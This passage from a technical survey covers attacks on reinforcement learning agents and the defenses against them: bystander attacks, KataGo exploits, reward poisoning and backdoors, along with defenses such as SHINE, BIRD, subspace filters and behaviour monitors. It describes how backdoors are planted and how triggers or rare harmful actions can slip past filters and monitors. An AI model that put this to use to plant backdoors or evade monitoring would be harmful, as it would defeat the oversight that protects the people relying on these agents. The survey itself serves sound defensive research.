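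A bystander usually doesn't know the victim's reward. The attack therefore rewards ways in which the victim could fail, such as damage and delay. A network M estimates this reward at each step from the attacker's limited observations oₜ. It learns by making the estimates add up to the episode's final result R, with the loss

(R − Σₜ M(oₜ))².

If a failed mission counts as 10 and the estimates add up to 7, the loss is 9. The attackers can then receive feedback during an episode instead of only at the end.

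The table gives the victims' success rates in percent. CAMP is a defense against false observations that trains a policy to have larger certified radii. All the results, including those for the defenses, come from the researchers who designed the attack.

| Task | Defense | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | None | 100 | 4 |
| | CAMP | 100 | 6 |
| | PATROL | 98 | 82 |
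| | PATROL, retrained attackers | 98 | 38 |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | None | 100 | 10 |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | None | 95 | 8 |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | None | 96 | 0 |
| Highway, three victim cars | None | 100 | 12 |
| Intersection, one victim car | None | 72 | 28 |
| | CAMP | 82 | 44 |

CAMP made almost no difference in StarCraft, as one would expect when the observations are true. At the intersection, the CAMP agent did better than the undefended one both with and without an attack. The attack lowered the CAMP agent's success rate by 38 points and the undefended agent's by 44, which is weak evidence of protection.

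PATROL worked well until Peng and colleagues retrained the attackers and changed how many there were. Its success rate was then 38%, still much better than the undefended agent's 4%, although they conclude that its robustness collapses. Because the test changed both at once, it doesn't show whether the new training or the different number of attackers made PATROL less effective. Ordinary retraining against fixed attackers had a more obvious drawback. On one StarCraft map, it raised the victims' success rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

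There was no equivalent of the masking test, so it is unclear how often the bystanders misled the victims and how often they just got in the way. If three hostile cars can block an intersection, even a perfect driver may not get through in time. Two published defenses and one simple retraining experiment are not enough evidence to claim that existing techniques can't practically defend against the attack.

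### Can more varied training close the gap?

Training reliably defeats an attack that doesn't change, so training against enough different attacks might leave none that a new attacker could find with little compute. Wang and colleagues found that once KataGo had trained on cyclic positions, the attacker needed more compute for each gain in its win rate. They thought it plausible that much more of this training would make a successful attack require too much compute to be practical.

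Finding attacks is the main bottleneck. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend faster ways to generate varied attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which an agent does badly, without training an attacker. Another option is to train a population of different agents against each other, so that each agent faces opponents that don't all share its weaknesses.

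The less optimistic reading is that each round removes the known weaknesses and leaves others. KataGo's networks learned to handle one kind of ring and then failed on another that looks almost the same to a person. Adding examples doesn't seem to have taught them to handle rings in general. Outside Go, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) followed attacks and defenses through eight generations on driving and humanoid robots. New attacks defeated earlier defenses, countermeasures undid some of the damage, and some failures persisted. The study included only one run per type of robot, so it shows that the pattern can occur but not how common it is.

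The first repair clearly made KataGo's official networks harder to attack, but later networks did not improve steadily. If varied training were gradually removing the vulnerability, attacks should need steadily more compute or win less often. The attacker of the 2022 network needed about 2,200 GPU days in total and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The corresponding figures were 3,400 GPU days and 47% for the May 2023 network, 4,500 and 65% for December 2023, and 3,700 and 75% for May 2024. The GPU totals are only a rough measure of difficulty because they also depend on how long the researchers chose to train and which earlier attackers they reused.

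The evidence so far favors the second reading for the methods researchers have tried. It doesn't rule out the first, because KataGo's official training used few adversarial positions and the nine-round experiment trained almost entirely against variants of one attack. These results also don't show how networks released after May 2024 would perform.

In all the attacks on KataGo, the attacker could also practice without limit against a version of the program that did not change. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defended program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, which could make this practice less useful. But if an agent learns from games against its opponents, they can influence its training data and could try to plant a backdoor that they trigger with later moves.

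## Defending against poisoned training and backdoors

KataGo's weakness arose from ordinary self-play, and attackers found it afterwards. An attacker who can interfere with training can create a weakness on purpose by poisoning the agent's rewards or planting a backdoor.

*Reward poisoning* falsifies the rewards so that the agent learns the wrong policy. If an attacker rewards the Pong agent for letting the ball past, the agent will play badly in every game, and a test that uses the true score will expose the problem. A *backdoored* agent plays normally until a *trigger* appears, such as a small white square in a corner of the screen, so an ordinary test won't reveal the backdoor. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) defines a backdoor as successful if the agent earns about as much as a normal agent when the trigger is absent and much less when it is present.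 The trigger must also have almost no effect on a normal agent, because otherwise it would be an observation attack that works on any policy.

### When reward poisoning can succeed

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, worked out when an attacker can cheaply force an agent to learn a chosen policy π†. The attacker sees every state, action and reward during training and may replace the reward r with a false one, r̂. The cost is the total change over all steps of T training episodes,

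C = Σ |r − r̂|.

They call a task attackable if the agent ends up following π† in all but a vanishing share of episodes while C grows more slowly than T, so the average cost per episode approaches zero.

To achieve this, the attacker leaves the reward alone when the agent does what π† would do and falsifies it when the agent does something else. An agent that learns well tries the other actions less and less often, so the attacker has to intervene less and less. This works only if false rewards can make the attacker's actions the best ones. The test is to find the largest margin ε* for which some set of false rewards satisfies

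Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε*

for every other action a in every state that π† visits. Q† stands for the Q-values under the false rewards. The task is attackable exactly when ε* is above zero.

The margin is not always positive because the theory covers *linear MDPs*, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features that describe each state and action. Suppose a car can steer left (−1), straight (0) or right (+1), and its reward is a constant plus a weight times the steering angle. Going straight then always earns the average of the other two rewards. An attacker can make left or right the best action, but no choice of constant and weight makes straight better than both. If the rewards are stored in a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the attacker has much more freedom, but a limit on the size of each change can still prevent the attacker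 from imposing some policies.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to estimate it first. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that this attacker's cost grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T training episodes, under extra conditions on the learner and on what the attacker can estimate. Training for 160,000 episodes instead of 10,000 would then multiply the cost by 8 rather than 16.

The test, which predicts whether an attack will succeed, was checked on HalfCheetah, Mountain Car and a pendulum. The attacker tried to make HalfCheetah run backwards, the car climb the wrong hill and the pendulum stay sideways. These tasks are not linear, so a network first learned features that made them approximately linear. The attack reached its goal in 97 to 100% of the cases where the test predicted success, and failed in 88 to 93% of the cases where the test predicted failure.

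The learned features differed from run to run, so the same task could count as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give no guarantee for the original environment, so a designer can't yet use the test to declare a robot's task safe. "Robust" here means only that an attacker can't force one particular policy with little tampering. An attacker who just wants the agent to fail can choose among many policies, and one who can tamper heavily can keep doing so in every episode.

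### Correcting false rewards

In 2020, Jingkang Wang and two colleagues proposed a way to harden training against random errors in the reward. A *reward confusion matrix* lists how likely each true reward is to appear as each observed reward. Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1 and either value flips 20% of the time. The agent then trains on 4/3 whenever it observes a 1 and on −1/3 whenever it observes a 0. If the true reward is 1, the average is

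0.8 · 4/3 + 0.2 · (−1/3) = 1,

and if the true reward is 0, the average is 0. The errors cancel out, although the individual rewards vary more, which can slow learning.

The defender doesn't need clean data to estimate the matrix. The method compares the rewards observed for the same state and action and treats the most common one as true. This works only if rewards take a few distinct values and errors are random and in the minority. The attacker described above falsifies the reward every time the agent takes an unwanted action, so the false reward is the most common one and the method treats it as true.

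The correction does not help against a typical backdoor either. If an attacker falsifies one reward in 4,000, and only when a trigger is visible, the estimated matrix will show almost no errors.

### How a backdoor gets into an agent

TrojDRL, a 2019 backdoor attack by Kiourti and colleagues, inserts a trigger into a few of the agent's training observations and adjusts the rewards so that the agent learns to misbehave when it sees the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues reported having to change 0.025% of the training data. Vyas later planted backdoors in grid-world agents by altering 16,000 to 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.020 to 0.025%.

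TrojDRL covers two kinds of attacker. One runs the whole training process, for example as a company that sells trained agents, and can change states, actions and rewards. The other controls only the environment, so it can change only states and rewards. The backdoor may make the agent take one chosen action or random ones.

Two later attacks by Rathbun and colleagues make defense harder. SleeperNets (2024) alters recorded episodes just before the agent learns from them. Adversarial inception (2025) keeps its false rewards within set limits, so a defense that looks for unusual rewards may miss it. In competitive games, the trigger can also be a sequence of legal moves by the opponent, so no single observation looks unusual.

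### Finding the trigger and retraining the agent

Retraining a suspect agent on clean episodes does not directly train away its response to a backdoor trigger, because the trigger never appears in those episodes. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried ordinary retraining on agents with TrojDRL backdoors. In Breakout, it raised the score with the trigger present from 33 to 309, compared with 445 for the same agent without the trigger. In Pong, it raised the score with the trigger present only from 2.1 to 3.0 and cut the score without the trigger from 16.9 to 7.1.

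SHINE (2024) therefore reconstructs the trigger before retraining:

1. Record episodes in which the trigger may have appeared, and find the time steps that led to failure.
2. Find the parts of the observation that most influenced the agent at those steps. These form the estimated trigger.
3. Retrain the agent to perform well with the estimated trigger present, while limiting how much its clean performance can fall.

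To use SHINE, the defender needs the agent's weights but doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like. The method's first step is its weak point because, if the attacker saves the trigger for one important moment, SHINE has nothing to analyze until after the attack has caused harm.

BIRD, a related method from 2023, can be used before the trigger appears. Poisoned rewards train the agent's value network to predict a high return when the trigger is visible, so BIRD searches for a small pattern that raises the estimated value. If adding this pattern lowers the actual return, BIRD classifies the agent as backdoored. It then resets the neurons that respond most to the pattern and retrains the agent.

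Both methods work well against TrojDRL. In Vyas's tests, the repaired Pong agents scored 20.9 with SHINE and 20.0 with BIRD, close to the maximum of 21. But neither method could repair an agent that Vyas had tampered with after training. That agent scored −20.4 after SHINE and −19.9 after BIRD. The repaired agents also did badly in Breakout and Space Invaders, although the thesis gives inconsistent scores for some of these tests.

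Vyas designed the attack and also ran the defenses, so a test by SHINE's or BIRD's developers would be useful. Still, the result shows that a defender can't rule out a backdoor by inspecting the training data. If the trainer is honest, a checksum of the original weights would reveal later tampering, but it would not help a buyer whose supplier planted the backdoor.

*PolicyCleanse* (2022) applies the same idea to competitive games. It uses reinforcement learning to search for opponent moves that act as triggers, and retrains the agent if it finds any. According to the paper, an attacker who knows about the method can interfere with it, but doing so would make the backdoor less effective and easier to notice.

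### Projecting observations onto normal data

Bharti and colleagues' 2022 defense leaves the agent's weights alone and filters its input. It records observations in a clean environment and finds the directions in which they vary most, as the PCA filter for driving does. Every later observation s becomes

ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ),

where μ is the average clean observation and the columns of U are the main directions, which together span the *safe subspace*. The policy then acts on ŝ.

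In the earlier example of two sensors that normally agree, suppose both should read 0.5. If the trigger changes the readings to 0.7 and 0.3, projection restores both to 0.5. If it changes only the first reading to 0.7, projection gives 0.6 for both, so part of the trigger remains. If it raises both to 0.7, projection leaves them unchanged.

The defense comes with a proof that the filtered agent performs almost as well as it would without the trigger, under these conditions:

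- Clean observations vary very little outside the safe subspace, and extreme values are rare.
- The policy is smooth, so a small change in the observation causes only a small change in its output.
- The trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, and its average size is limited.

This guarantee mainly restricts the direction of an attack, whereas the certificates from randomized smoothing limit its size. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same projection to agents that control mobile networks and confirms that recovery gets worse as more of the trigger lies inside the safe subspace. It also uses the distance between s and ŝ as an alarm, like the PCA check for path planning, but this alarm misses the same triggers as the filter.

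*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested the restriction on direction in Breakout, where the player removes tiles from a wall with a ball. Bharti and colleagues had used a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the corner as the trigger, and the filter removed it. Vyas and colleagues instead used a missing tile where the game would not normally produce one. The filter left the tile missing, and the agent's score did not recover, however many clean samples they used. This is unsurprising, since tiles disappear in every normal game and the safe subspace has to represent the gaps.

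The filter also keeps most of its input. The Breakout agent's input has 28,224 dimensions, and the safe subspace needed about 20,000 dimensions for the agent to play well. Spanning that many dimensions takes at least as many observations, which fits Vyas's finding that the defense needed about 21,000 clean samples to neutralize the white square.

Yu and colleagues got much weaker results with this defense. In Breakout, it raised the score with the trigger present from 33 to 221 but cut the clean score from 445 to 212. In Seaquest, it cut the clean score from 1,663 to 902. One possible reason is that the defense had too little data. In their timing test, they gave it ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, or no more than 20,000 observations.

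The reported computing times also differ. Vyas and colleagues write that the method ran for several days, longer than training the agent. Yu and colleagues needed 56 minutes to set it up, after which 1,000 episodes took 77 minutes instead of 14, so even by their lower figures the agent takes more than five times as long to run.

### Monitoring the agent's neurons

A trigger that looks normal on the screen may cause unusual activity inside the network, because the agent has learned to respond to it. Vyas and colleagues built a monitor to detect this activity. It needs the agent's weights and 10,000 clean episodes, but no example of a trigger. For each of 64 neurons, it records the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of normal activity, and it raises an alarm when too many neurons fall outside their ranges. Each neuron is outside its range 4% of the time in normal operation, so the alarm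 threshold has to be higher than the two or three neurons that are typically outside at once.

The test used MiniGrid, a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The lava's position changes between episodes. When some of the lava squares formed a cross, the backdoor made the agent walk into the lava. The cross is actually present in the environment, so a detector of falsified observations would miss it.

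The monitor flagged 92% of episodes with the trigger and 3% of clean ones. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about 3% of the alarms would be correct. As with AD3, the detection rate may be optimistic because it comes from the best of many settings, here nine pairs of percentiles combined with 80 alarm thresholds. But most of the nine pairs separated triggered episodes from clean ones well, so the result doesn't depend on choosing one particular pair.

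Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or another fallback after an alarm, but they did not measure the return with such a fallback. Their monitor evaluates whole episodes, yet their 1,000 episodes with the trigger contained only 3,219 observations of it, about three per episode. To keep the agent out of the lava, the monitor would need to raise an alarm within those few steps.

### Monitoring the agent's behavior

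A defender who can't see inside the network can still watch what the agent does. BehaviorGuard compares the probability p_k of each action k with its mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k in clean episodes, and computes a drift score,

½ · Σₖ ((p_k − μ_k)/σ_k)².

Suppose the normal probabilities of three actions average 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 give a score of 0.25, while 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 12.25.

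The threshold for a single step is the score that 5% of clean steps exceed. To reduce false alarms, BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five consecutive steps exceed it. Then, at each step, it has a 50% chance of replacing the agent's action with the most common action at the same time step in clean episodes. The defender needs clean episodes and the agent's action probabilities, but not its weights or any knowledge of the trigger.

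The table gives the average scores that Yu and colleagues measured over 1,000 episodes, without and with the TrojDRL trigger.

| Defense | Breakout: clean | trigger | Space Invaders: clean | trigger | Seaquest: clean | trigger | Pong: clean | trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 722 | 114 | 1,663 | 141 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 626 | 653 | 1,684 | 1,631 | not reported | not reported |
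| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 880 | 952 | not reported | not reported | 18.2 | 17.9 |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 775 | 783 | 1,673 | 1,656 | 18.5 | 18.2 |

SHINE and BehaviorGuard both restored the agents completely. BehaviorGuard took 19 minutes to set up and made the agent about 18% slower, while SHINE took almost seven hours to find the trigger and retrain the agent.

BehaviorGuard's main advantage is against attacks that hide their traces in the reward. Yu and colleagues measure the share of the lost return that a defense recovers, where 1 means full recovery to the clean level. Under an attack modeled on adversarial inception, BehaviorGuard scored 1.09, SHINE 0.72 and BIRD 0.64. When the trigger was a sequence of four screens, the scores were 0.98, 0.88 and 0.74. In competitive games where the opponent's moves were the trigger, BehaviorGuard's lead over SHINE was small. In You Shall Not Pass,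 the victim won 48% of games with BehaviorGuard and 47% with SHINE, up from 18% with neither.

In those competitive games, BehaviorGuard caught 88 to 92% of the episodes that contained the trigger, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required an extra measure of how abruptly the drift scores change, because an agent's normal behavior varies with its opponent. Without that measure, the detection rate fell to 45 to 52%.

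BehaviorGuard's score on Breakout is suspiciously high. The defended agent scored 518 with the trigger present, while the undefended agent scored 445 without it, even though BehaviorGuard leaves at least half of the actions to the backdoored policy. The scores are averages over 1,000 episodes, so they are too precise for the difference to be chance. Yu and colleagues attribute slight gains of this kind to a regularizing effect but did not test the explanation.

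BehaviorGuard's replacement actions are another reason for caution, because it chooses them by time step and ignores the current screen. In Breakout, the right move depends on where the ball is, so an action that was right at step 300 of earlier games is useful only if the current game has unfolded in much the same way. Choosing actions by time step would not work for a car in traffic. A fallback policy that uses the current observation would be safer, provided it doesn't share the backdoor.

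*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses a different measure of unusual behavior that requires even less access. Its monitor uses only the agent's observations and actions, and learns from episodes in a clean environment. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty is lower for situations similar to those in its data. If the uncertainty for a completely new situation is 1, one similar example might reduce it to 0.09 and ten to 0.01. When the backdoor makes the agent do something it never did in the clean episodes, the uncertainty stays high and the monitor flags the step.

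Across seven games, a step with an active backdoor got a higher anomaly score than a clean step about 86% of the time, both when the trigger was in the observation and when it consisted of opponent moves. A harmless situation missing from the clean episodes would also look suspicious.

Both behavior monitors depend on the backdoor making the agent act unusually, and BehaviorGuard needs the change to last for at least five steps. Vyas argues that the most dangerous backdoor may cause a harmful action only rarely, because rare misbehavior is harder to notice. One wrong turn of a steering wheel can cause a crash before BehaviorGuard intervenes. Yu and colleagues have also not tested a backdoor that keeps the drift score low.
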